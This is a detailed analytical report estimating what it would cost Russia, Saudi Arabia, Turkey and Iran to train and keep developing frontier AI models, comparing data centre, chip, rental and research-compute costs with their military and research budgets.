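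Construction takes time even with unlimited money. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) reports that contractors began clearing the land in May 2024. The first two buildings, which together hold 255,000 H100-equivalents, were running 19 months later, and the eighth and last opened in November 2026. SpaceXAI was much faster. It had the first 239 megawatts of Colossus 2 running within eight months of starting to clear land next to an existing building, and it powered them with gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. At least three of OpenAI's seven American Stargate sites will also have their own gas plants to avoid the queue for a grid connection. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that this probably saves time and raises the cost. If a state broke ground on the reference cluster today and built as fast as these companies do, it could perhaps switch the cluster on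 between August 2027 and the middle of 2028.

### How fast the record is moving

In August 2024, the largest AI data center in the world had about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 opened with 100,000 a few weeks later, and Colossus 2 now has almost fifteen times that number. Epoch AI estimates that the record doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year, but this estimate is based on only ten record-holders, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. The reference cluster would have come close to the record in June 2025, but would be only a fifth of the record size in December 2026.

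Cost has grown more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest data center has doubled every ten months. Assuming a fixed price per watt, the cost of owning the largest data center has grown at the same rate, about 2.3-fold a year.

Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will reach 1.8 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027, at a cost of $58 billion. In June it expected no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of that year, when Google's Goodnight site would reach 2 million in October and a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which it tentatively assigns to Meta, would reach 3.5 million in November. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows that on 30 October the institute cut its projection for the full Cedar Rapids site to about 2.3 million. Its *Largest AI data centers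 ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives a projection of 2,263 megawatts in 2028 for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which would cost about $86 billion at the standard price.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) lists plans for a site, also in Texas, with 3.6 million H100-equivalents for $53 billion. That is under $15,000 each, less than half the price at Aiken, and would bring the cost of the reference cluster down to a little over $4 billion. The saving depends on chips that do about twice as much computing per watt, and much of it would disappear if Nvidia raised its price per watt to match. By the time a state could buy such chips, a leading run would probably be larger than 10^27 FLOP.

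Owners divide large sites among several users and many jobs, and at the biggest sites they may never devote most of the capacity to a single model. A state can therefore match a run of 10^27 FLOP without a $38 billion site, but it needs one if it also wants to run experiments, serve its own population and start the next model before the first is finished.

### Buying or renting

A state could rent its hardware, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. In May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement to take over all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, which shows that a customer can rent a whole cluster of the reference size, even from a competitor.

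Prices for deals this large are mostly secret. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) examined a contract for Google's chips that the companies had described only as worth tens of billions of dollars for more than a gigawatt. Those terms could mean about $12 billion a year for five years, for 1.2 gigawatts of total power, or roughly one gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI calculates that one gigawatt of IT power would cost an owner $8.5 billion a year. On these figures, the tenant pays about 40% more than the owner's cost but avoids paying $38 billion upfront.

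At that rate the reference cluster would rent for about $3 billion a year, or $15 billion over five years. Buying it would cost $10 billion, plus perhaps $0.7 billion for five years of electricity. Renting for only 100 days would be far cheaper, at $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion, but an owner might not agree to it. An owner who rents out 290,000 chips for three months then has to find another customer, so a state should expect to be offered leases of years rather than months, which would mean committing to about ten times the $1.4 billion cost of the run.

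Renting also leaves someone else in control of the hardware, which for the four states would usually be an American company. The American order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off its two best models concerned finished models, not rented chips, but a cloud company under the same jurisdiction could receive a similar order, possibly in the middle of a training run. A state that had kept copies of the half-trained weights would still have the model but would need another cluster of the same size to finish it.

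Buying removes this risk but leaves smaller ones, since the owner still needs spare parts and software updates from abroad. Who uses the chips also matters. The Emirati company G42 owns the chips for Stargate UAE, but the user is OpenAI. Epoch AI projected in June that the first 250,000 H100-equivalents there would be running by December 2026, with 2 million by the start of 2028. A Gulf state can therefore host a cluster of the reference size, owned by a national company, without training a frontier model on it.

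Turkey and Saudi Arabia can choose between buying and renting hardware. Russia and Iran cannot legally do either with American hardware, so Chinese prices matter most to them.

### What a Chinese cluster would cost

Huawei's best chip for this purpose is the Ascend 950DT, due at the end of 2026. It has no public price, so Epoch AI assumes $20,000, half the price of a B300, and calculates that the B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. That comparison uses 4-bit numbers, which suit running a model better than training one. In 8-bit arithmetic, the Huawei chip does about half as much as an H100 and the B300 about two and a half times as much, so the B300's advantage per dollar is closer to 2.5 times.

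The reference cluster would need about 570,000 of these chips, which would cost $11.5 billion, compared with $4.6 billion for the 115,000 B300s. That is more 950DTs than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026. The buildings would also have to be larger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia needs 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the power Meta needs at Aiken for the same capacity. With the extra buildings, servers and network, the Chinese cluster would probably cost around $20 billion.

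Other comparisons are more favorable to Huawei. ChinaTalk estimates that a 400-megawatt Chinese site filled with Huawei's CloudMatrix systems costs $6.6 billion, against $9.6 billion for an American site filled with Nvidia racks, and delivers about half as much usable computation. That makes it only a third more expensive per unit of computation. Part of the reason is that construction costs $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States. The larger reason is that ChinaTalk measured how much work the chips can do at the rate their memory supplies data, and Huawei is strongest in memory. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's B300 offer equal memory speed per dollar. A 2025 forum discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, put Huawei's overall disadvantage at about twofold.

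Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different parts of training. Pre-training is mostly dense arithmetic, so the 2.5-fold gap is the better guide there. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time waiting for memory, so Huawei's weaker arithmetic would matter less in a run that relied heavily on it. A range of $13 billion to $25 billion for the reference cluster covers both cases.

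Software problems push the real cost towards the top of that range or beyond it. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy, badly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. If these problems lowered utilisation from 40% to 30%, a state would need a third more chips, raising the cost of a $20 billion cluster to about $27 billion.

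Chinese developers' choices give mixed evidence on whether domestic chips are suitable for large-scale training. TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. They are for answering users, and DeepSeek has no current plans to train on them. However, the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. If Meituan is right, large-scale training on Chinese chips is possible, but the reference cluster would need more than ten times as many chips working together, and a foreign buyer would have to manage that without Huawei's engineers nearby.

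## What a year of frontier development costs

Final training runs account for only a small part of what a frontier developer spends on computing. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, the computing used to develop models rather than serve customers. Denain and Wu attribute about $500 million of that to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, basic research, unreleased models, and synthetic data, which is training material generated by other models.

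Data from one company in one year is weak evidence. In January 2026, two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to publish their spending on R&D compute, so Denain and Wu could repeat the analysis.

| Developer | Spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
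| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The R&D totals for the two Chinese companies come from their accounts. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu converted each released model's FLOP to dollars with the same formula that gives $1.4 billion for the reference run. They matched each period's spending with the models released a quarter later, since a company pays for computing months before it releases the model. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, the price of a chip-hour and the size of any model whose developer had disclosed too little. Each repetition used the same chip-hour price for all models, so an error in that price shifts every cost in the same direction and doesn't average out.

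MiniMax's share is the least certain because much of it depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low, because the R&D total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's share is more likely to be too high, since the company reported only what it paid outside providers and left out its own hardware.

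These are also shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending because experiments waste more chip time, as jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs.

Cottier and colleagues' median of 2.2 times the final run is much lower because it covers only the work on one particular model, whereas Denain and Wu counted everything a company spent on R&D in a year, including work on later models and ideas that led nowhere. The broader count is the right one for a state that wants to keep developing models. At the three shares in the table, a developer that made a single $1.4 billion run each year would spend between $6 billion and $15 billion on R&D compute. (The low end assumes MiniMax's share, which may reflect how much a follower can copy.)

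### OpenAI and Anthropic, year by year

The leading developers spend far more than that. The totals below cover only computing, and all except OpenAI's 2024 figure include the cost of serving customers.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $0.4 billion |
| 2024 | $5 billion (R&D only) | – |
| 2025 | about $16 billion | about $6.8 billion |
| 2026 | about $50 billion (planned) | $18.8 billion by the end of September |

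OpenAI's figures are less reliable than Anthropic's. According to Epoch AI, the 2025 total comes from media reports and the 2026 total from testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic's 2026 figures are better documented because it had to file accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Its 2025 total is Epoch AI's sum of press reports of $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving, which Epoch AI calls somewhat speculative. Both companies' figures leave out the computing that cloud companies use when they sell access to these models themselves, which Epoch AI thinks would add roughly a quarter to either developer's computing capacity.

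Anthropic's compute spending was $433 million in 2023 and has roughly quadrupled every year since, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's has tripled each year. Anthropic's spending grew even faster within 2026. It spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves $3.3 billion for the first. In the third quarter, computing took 58% of revenue, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. That works out at $9.8 billion, three times the first-quarter figure.

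The reference figure of $40–50 billion for a year of frontier computing is based on these two companies. The lower end is Anthropic's third-quarter spending multiplied by four, and the upper end is OpenAI's planned spending for 2026. Anthropic's spending for the calendar year will be lower, probably around $30 billion, because the company was spending much less at the start of the year.

Part of the jump in the third quarter came from higher prices. Anthropic told investors that $5.0 billion of the quarter's computing was under short-term commitments and "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That $5.0 billion was about half of the quarter's total. The company normally books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly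 revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*), but demand had exceeded its plans.

Anthropic's agreement to rent Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 shows how expensive computing capacity can be at short notice. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's entire computing bill for 2025, and suspects that it includes a large premium. A state that decided today to start a frontier programme and begin training in 2027 would be bidding against Anthropic in the same market.

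### Research and serving

A state programme might need far less computing for users than a company, which has to run chatbots and programming assistants for customers around the clock and pay for every answer. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that, by the company's own estimate, most of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. The split was similar in 2025, when R&D took about 60% of Anthropic's computing and OpenAI's projected $9 billion of R&D compute was 56% of its total.

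Two-thirds of Anthropic's current $40 billion a year is about $27 billion, and 56% of OpenAI's $50 billion is $28 billion. A state with no customers to serve would save less than half of the total and would still have to spend about $25–30 billion a year to match a leading developer's research computing at 2026 rates. These estimates apply older shares to newer totals, so they could be off by several billion dollars in either direction.

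Z.ai, which has few customers, spent $183 million on R&D compute and $9 million on serving in the first half of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A government would presumably want its ministries and armed forces to use its model, so its share for serving would fall between Z.ai's 5% and Anthropic's third.

The $1.4 billion reference run is about 5% of the $27 billion spent on research computing, roughly half the share that final runs took at OpenAI in 2024. This comparison is a little unfair because a leading developer makes several final runs a year. Still, a government that budgets only for the final run leaves out most of the research that makes the run worth doing.

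Some of that computing now replaces human work. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026, and safety work about 6% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). If that week was typical, the AI-driven share would cost about $3 billion a year.

### Staff

The $40–50 billion covers computing alone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion that quarter. Subtracting $9.8 billion for computing and an apparently one-off $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity leaves $5.7 billion, or about $23 billion a year. That is an upper limit on staff pay, since it also includes sales, offices and other expenses.

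Anthropic's published figures also give a rough minimum for staff costs. Its adjusted profit for the quarter, which leaves out share-based pay and the donations, was about $2.5 billion, while its actual operating loss was $567 million. The donations account for $2 billion of the $3.1 billion difference, so employees received roughly $1.1 billion in shares during the quarter, or more than $4 billion at a yearly rate, not counting salaries.

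The Chinese developers spend much less on staff. Epoch AI found that Z.ai spent $72 million on staff in half a year, 23% of its total costs, and MiniMax spent $48 million in nine months, 15% of its total. A Turkish or Iranian programme might come closer to matching pay on that scale, though it would have to persuade good researchers to accept it.

A state that tried to do everything Anthropic does except sales might need about as many people. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that Anthropic had revenue of about $14 million per employee. Its revenue was then running at $30–45 billion a year, which implies perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 staff. If a state hired 2,000 people at an average of $1 million each, which is generous for any civil service but modest for Silicon Valley, the payroll would be $2 billion a year. That is well under a tenth of the cost of research computing, a far smaller share than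 staff accounted for in the older models that Cottier and colleagues studied. The state would also have to pay in cash, because it could not offer recruits shares that they expect to rise in value.

### What 2027 might cost

Most of the spending in a programme that starts now will come in 2027 or later, when keeping pace will cost more. How much more depends mainly on whether the leading developers can keep tripling their spending. The slower case below assumes that their spending grows 1.7-fold, the rate at which the largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending.

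| Yearly cost of computing | 2026 rate | 2027, tripling | 2027, slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including serving | $40–50 billion | $120–150 billion | $70–85 billion |
| R&D only | $25–30 billion | $75–90 billion | $43–51 billion |

Epoch AI bases its argument for a slowdown on the supply of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. At the end of 2025 they had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI computing capacity, and the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half. That share can't keep growing indefinitely. If the two companies start at 20% and grow a third faster than the world total, they reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

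After that, their computing can grow only as fast as the industry's as a whole. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the total capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. To keep quadrupling its computing, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even allowing for cheaper chips. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

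By Epoch AI's own arithmetic, though, there is still room for growth in 2027, so the argument is a good reason to expect slower growth by the end of the decade but a weaker one to expect it next year. In *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview, the chip analyst argues that OpenAI and Anthropic will have most of the world's computing power by 2028 because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. That would bring the limit on growth closer, but only after another year or so of very fast growth, and mid-sized states would be among those outbid.

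Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* argues that lack of money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to expanding AI compute. It identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres. Much of it was arranged in early 2026, before the company's revenue rose sharply, so lenders were evidently willing to lend against expected revenue.

Signed contracts are a better guide to 2027 spending than growth rates. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, read the filing as committing Anthropic to about $45.8 billion of longer-term computing in the year to September 2027, plus $4.3 billion that depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing. They list separately two agreements with SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is available. The total is about $87 billion. But either side can end the SpaceX agreements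 with 90 days' notice from early 2027, and without them the total is about $50 billion.

OpenAI's computing costs can be roughly estimated from its power capacity, as a check. The company expects to have capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts as an example. If capacity grows to 12 gigawatts from five or six at the start of the year, as outside forecasters expect, it will average almost nine. A gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year to own or about $12 billion to rent, so the total would be $75–105 billion. The same method gives $31–44 billion for 2026, less than the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend, so it probably underestimates the cost.

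Both checks mostly give results between the slowdown and a full tripling. About $100 billion is a reasonable single guess for what the biggest spender will spend in 2027, but $150 billion would not be surprising.

### Gross and net cost

The figures so far are gross costs. Revenue from customers offsets some of a developer's spending, but the share varies widely.

| Developer and period | Total costs | Revenue | Share of costs recovered |
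|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $34.5 billion | $33.2 billion | 96% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | $4.5 billion | 46% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $34 billion | $13.1 billion | 38% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $314 million | $53 million | 17% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $312 million | $27 million | 9% |

The OpenAI row comes from leaked accounts, which Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats as reported rather than filed. The other 2025 rows come from Epoch AI, and the first row is derived from the revenue and operating losses in Anthropic's filing.

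Anthropic runs one of the most expensive research programmes in the world, but its net cost is small. In the third quarter of 2026 it lost $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, a loss of 3%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company has raised $141 billion since its founding and still has $131 billion. It has so far used about $10 billion of its investors' money, roughly what it spends on computing in a single quarter.

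A state programme without foreign customers would look much more like Z.ai than Anthropic. It would avoid most of the cost of serving models, but it would still have to pay the $25–30 billion for research computing, with almost no revenue to offset it. Its net cost could therefore be far larger than Anthropic's, even though the programme would be smaller.

If Saudi Arabia tried to sell its model abroad, it would enter a market where the leaders are cutting prices. According to Nolan, price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. A model somewhat behind the frontier would also have to compete with free open-weight models. MiniMax and Z.ai, which already sell to the large Chinese market, recovered less than a fifth of their costs.

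Revenue alone is a poor test of what a government gets from a national model. The state might use the model to plan military operations, find weaknesses in an enemy's software or help run a tax office, all without earning any revenue. Leaving out such uses understates what the state gets for its money, possibly by a lot.

The civilian part of that benefit is easier to estimate, because a national model could replace services that the country would otherwise buy from abroad. In August 2026, customers worldwide were paying OpenAI and Anthropic a combined total of about $105 billion a year (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Turkey produces a little over 1% of the world's economic output. If it accounts for the same share of those payments, replacing all the services it buys from the two companies would save about $1.4 billion a year, around 5% of the cost of the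 research computing. Spending on AI is growing quickly, so both the saving and the cost of keeping pace would grow.

The military value of a state's own model has no market price. It depends on how much better the model is than the best one the army could download, and on how likely foreign suppliers are to cut off access to anything better. A government that expects a war might reasonably value the model at many billions of dollars a year. It would still have to pay for chips or rented computing in dollars or another currency that foreign sellers accept, and a model that only its own army uses earns no foreign currency.

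## Defence and research budgets set against the costs

A state that wants a frontier model for military reasons will probably compare the model's cost with its existing military spending. The usual source for military spending figures is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which compiles them from public documents. For 2025, SIPRI (2026) puts Russia at about $190 billion (third in the world), Saudi Arabia at $83.2 billion (eighth), Turkey at $30.0 billion (18th) and Iran at $7.4 billion (38th).

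These totals cover much more than weapons. SIPRI tries to include pay, pensions, operations, construction and military research, and to leave out policing and veterans' benefits. *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026), SIPRI's press release for the figures, notes that armaments are usually a minority of a country's military spending.

SIPRI marks the Russian and Saudi figures as its own estimates. Russia's spending has become harder to estimate during the war in Ukraine. About 79% of its national defence budget was classified in 2025, up from 73% the year before.

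Iran's figure is not marked this way, but it is probably the least complete of the four. It covers only the official military budget, and Iran funds parts of its missile and drone programmes outside that budget, often with money from oil sales. SIPRI says the official figures "almost certainly understate" the true level but does not say by how much.

All four figures predate the 2026 war with Iran, though they do cover the year of its 12-day war with Israel in June 2025.

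### Budgets for 2026 and 2027

Russia's 2027 budget, which Vladimir Putin signed at the end of November, allocates 17.1 trillion roubles to the military, or $203 billion according to Reuters' *Russia raises 2027 military spending by 27%, budget documents show* (2026). That is more than in any earlier year of the full-scale war, according to Meduza's *Putin signs Russia’s 2027–2029 budget, which allocates a record 17.1 trillion rubles* (2026).

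Russia's record 2027 budget may be only slightly larger than its actual spending in 2026. The government planned to spend 12.1 trillion roubles in 2026, but Meduza reports that Bloomberg's sources expect the real total to approach 17 trillion, or about $200 billion. The actual amount is classified.

Russia puts some military spending outside the defence section of its budget, and SIPRI tries to include it. The 2025 budget gave the military 13.5 trillion roubles, or about $160 billion at the exchange rate Reuters used, while SIPRI's estimate was $190 billion. If the ratio between the two figures stays the same, Russia's spending in 2027 will be nearer $240 billion by SIPRI's definition.

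Saudi Arabia plans to spend about 263 billion riyals on its military in 2027, roughly 9 billion more than it expects to spend in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). At the fixed rate of 3.75 riyals to the dollar, that is $70 billion, up from $68 billion. The rise is small for a country that is fighting Yemen's Houthis from the air and whose cities are under missile and drone attack. Both amounts are below SIPRI's figure of $83.2 billion for 2025, probably because SIPRI counts some forces that the Saudi budget lists under other headings.

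Turkey's figure depends heavily on which forces it includes. In mid-October, when Su (2026), in *2027 bütçesi açıklandı*, reported the budget proposal, a dollar cost 49.5 lira. At that rate, the published versions for 2027 are:

| What it covers | Lira | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry alone | 1.53 trillion | $31 billion |
| Defence | 2.21 trillion | $45 billion |
| Defence and internal security | 3.45 trillion | $70 billion |

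The first row comes from *2027 bütçesi 27,3 trilyon lira* (Duyan, 2026), and the other two come from *Türkiye’nin 2027 Savunma ve Güvenlik Bütçesi 3,45 Trilyon Liraya Ulaştı* (Şencan, 2026). A one-gigawatt site would cost 123% of the first budget but only 55% of the third. The middle row is the closest to what the other states report, but its dollar value is still a little high because the lira has been losing value for years. If a dollar costs 10–15% more lira on average in 2027, Turkey's defence budget will be worth about $40 billion.

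That would still be a large increase on 2025. Turkey's defence minister, Yaşar Güler, told parliament in November that the war following American and Israeli attacks on Iran had increased the country's security risks, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Milli Savunma Bakanlığının 2027 yılı bütçesi TBMM Plan ve Bütçe Komisyonunda*.

This report has to use Iran's 2025 figure for later years too. It is a poor guide to what Iran spends now, because a war raises military needs while damage and a falling currency leave the government with fewer dollars to meet them.

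### Which exchange rate to use

All these figures use market exchange rates, the rates at which a government can buy dollars. Economists often prefer purchasing-power rates, which are based on what the same basket of goods costs in each country. Labour, rent and services cost less in poorer countries, so purchasing-power rates make their budgets look larger.

The choice between market and purchasing-power exchange rates matters for Russia, whose economy is nearly three times as large at purchasing-power rates. If the same ratio held for military spending, Russia's $190 billion would become more than $500 billion, and a year of a leading developer's computing would cost less than 10% of that instead of 21–26%.

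The larger figure, adjusted for purchasing power, reasonably indicates how many soldiers and shells Russia gets for its money. But low Russian wages do not make Nvidia or Huawei chips cheaper. A state that imports its hardware has to pay in dollars or yuan, so the market exchange rate is the right one for most of the cost of a training run.

Some of the costs are local, though. The building, land and power connections for a one-gigawatt site cost $12 billion in the United States. If Russia could get them for a third of that, the whole site would cost $30 billion, or 16% of its military spending instead of 20%. The real saving would be smaller, because transformers and cooling equipment are partly imported too. Cheaper staff would help even less, since pay is a small part of the total.

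Market rates also have a drawback, because they fluctuate. SIPRI originally put Russia's 2024 spending at $149 billion, according to The Star's *World military spending hits $2.7 trillion in record 2024 surge* (2025). Spending rose 28% in dollars, to $190 billion in 2025, but only 5.9% after inflation. Most of the difference comes from Russian inflation and a stronger rouble. The rouble could easily weaken again. If a dollar cost 100 roubles, as it did for a while in late 2024, the 2027 budget would be worth $171 billion instead of $203 billion.

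Iran's exchange rate is much more uncertain because the country has several. The official rates give more dollars per rial than the open market, where a dollar cost more than a million rials by the end of 2025. If the Iranian state had to buy its dollars at twice the rate behind SIPRI's figure, its $7.4 billion military budget would buy only $3.7 billion of imports. Off-budget oil money, on the other hand, could plausibly double the total to about $15 billion. Across that range, one training run would take 9% to 38% of Iran's military spending, and the reference cluster 68% to 270%. A one-gigawatt site would cost at least two and a half times the military budget even at $15 billion.

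Converted at purchasing-power rates, Iran's budget would be about five times larger, or roughly the price of that one-gigawatt site, but Iran still could not buy the site with it.

### Research budgets

Training a frontier model is a research project, so its cost can also be compared with national spending on research and development (R&D). The broadest measure is gross R&D spending, the total that companies, universities and the government spend on research of every kind.

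Official R&D totals are published late, so the dollar figures here are estimates. Each is the country's recent ratio of R&D spending to GDP multiplied by its 2025 GDP, which is derived from SIPRI's figures.

| | Economy in 2025 | R&D as a share of output | Gross R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $2.5 trillion | about 1% | about $25 billion |
| Turkey | $1.6 trillion | about 1.4% | about $22 billion |
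| Saudi Arabia | $1.3 trillion | a little over 0.5% | about $7 billion |
| Iran | $0.35 trillion | about 0.8% | about $3 billion |

These figures could be off by about a fifth for Russia, Turkey and Saudi Arabia, and by more for Iran. This table and SIPRI's totals both include military research, so adding them together would count some money twice.

Turkey spends about three times as much as Saudi Arabia on research, although Saudi Arabia's military budget is almost three times Turkey's. Turkey's research spending is close to Russia's.

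All four are small next to the leading AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic each now spend $25–30 billion a year on research computing alone. That is at least as much as Russia's companies, universities and ministries together spend on research in all fields, and more than Turkey's do.

Purchasing power matters more here than in the military comparison, because researchers' wages make up much of an R&D budget. Russia's $25 billion pays for about as much scientific work as $70 billion would in the United States. This makes it cheaper to employ the mathematicians and engineers a programme needs, but it does not lower the price of chips.

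A government controls only part of a country's gross R&D spending. The state funds most research in Russia and Iran, while companies fund most of it in Turkey. The Turkish budget for 2027 gives the state's research, development and innovation programme 125.9 billion lira, or about $2.5 billion, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Şehit yakınları ve gaziler için 2027 yılı bütçesinde 30 milyar lira ayrıldı*. A separate space and aviation programme gets 24.6 billion lira, or about $0.5 billion.

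One training run at $1.4 billion would take more than half the budget of Turkey's research programme. The "usable" language model costed for Brazil and Mexico would take at most about half a percent of that budget, which may be why so many national AI programmes attempt nothing more expensive.

### The four bills as shares of each budget

The military figures below are SIPRI's for 2025, and the gross R&D figures are the estimates above.

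| Budget | Size | One run, $1.4 billion | Cluster, $10 billion | One-gigawatt site, $38 billion | Year of computing, $40–50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, military | $190 billion | 0.7% | 5% | 20% | 21–26% |
| Saudi Arabia, military | $83.2 billion | 1.7% | 12% | 46% | 48–60% |
| Turkey, military | $30.0 billion | 5% | 33% | 127% | 133–167% |
| Iran, military | $7.4 billion | 19% | 135% | 510% | 540–680% |
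| Russia, gross R&D | $25 billion | 6% | 40% | 150% | 160–200% |
| Turkey, gross R&D | $22 billion | 6% | 45% | 170% | 180–230% |
| Saudi Arabia, gross R&D | $7 billion | 20% | 140% | 540% | 570–710% |
| Iran, gross R&D | $3 billion | 47% | 330% | 1,270% | 1,330–1,670% |
| Turkey, state R&D programme (2027) | $2.5 billion | 55% | 390% | 1,500% | 1,600–2,000% |

A single training run costs little compared with the Russian and Saudi military budgets, but for Turkey it is comparable to a substantial weapons programme. SIPRI reports that the special fund for the Turkish arms industry received 22% of the country's military spending in 2025, or about $6.6 billion. One run would cost a fifth of that amount, and the cluster would cost one and a half times as much as the fund received.

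The middle columns overstate the burden of buying hardware because they compare a one-off purchase with a single year's budget. Spread over its working life, one gigawatt costs about $8.5 billion a year. That is 4% of Russia's military spending, 10% of Saudi Arabia's, 28% of Turkey's and 115% of Iran's. The reference cluster, at about $2.2 billion a year, would take 7% of Turkey's and 30% of Iran's. These yearly figures apply only to a state that can borrow or spread its payments.

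Russia and Iran would also pay more for the cluster than the table shows if they had to build it from Chinese chips. It would then cost $13 billion to $25 billion, which is 7–13% of Russia's military spending and 180–340% of Iran's.

The last column, however, includes the cost of serving customers, which a state might not have. Research computing alone, at $25–30 billion a year, would take 13–16% of the Russian military budget, 30–36% of the Saudi one, 83–100% of the Turkish one and 340–410% of the Iranian one. Even this would realistically still be out of reach for Turkey, since no government is going to spend at least five-sixths of its military budget on computing.

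Other mid-sized states are in a similar position. In SIPRI's ranking for 2025, 32 countries had military spending above $10 billion, the price of the reference cluster. Only 15 spent more than $38 billion, and Canada, in 16th place, spent slightly less. Ten spent more than $50 billion, the upper estimate of a leading developer's annual computing costs.

The costs look smaller for Saudi Arabia when compared with its total state budget, which is $371 billion for 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Saudi Arabia approves $371 billion budget for 2027*. A one-gigawatt site would cost about 10% of that, and a year of a leading developer's computing would cost 11–13%.

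### The same comparison in 2024 and 2027

This comparison would have given a different result in 2024. The largest training run that year, for GPT-4.5, cost $400 million to $500 million, and OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing.

SIPRI's first figures for military spending in 2024 were $149 billion for Russia and, as reported by Daily Sabah, $80.3 billion for Saudi Arabia and $25 billion for Turkey. Iran's was $7.9 billion, according to The News' *An overview of global military expenditure*. SIPRI has since revised its data, but probably not by enough to affect this comparison. A run like GPT-4.5's would have cost about 0.3% of Russia's military spending, 0.6% of Saudi Arabia's, 2% of Turkey's and 6% of Iran's.

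If the cost of a leading run keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, it would reach about $3.4 billion in 2027. That is 1.7% of Russia's new military budget, 5% of Saudi Arabia's and 8% of Turkey's, so all three could still afford it. It would be 46% of Iran's 2025 military spending. If hardware costs also keep growing at their long-run rate, the cluster for such a run would cost around $25 billion. That is more than half of Turkey's 2027 defence budget, while today's reference cluster would take a third of its 2025 spending.

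The yearly cost of development has changed much faster than the cost of a run:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer's computing | $5 billion | $16 billion | $40–50 billion | about $100 billion |
| Share of Russia's military spending | 3% | 8% | 21–26% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia's | 6% | 19% | 48–60% | 143% |
| Turkey's | 20% | 53% | 133–167% | 225% |
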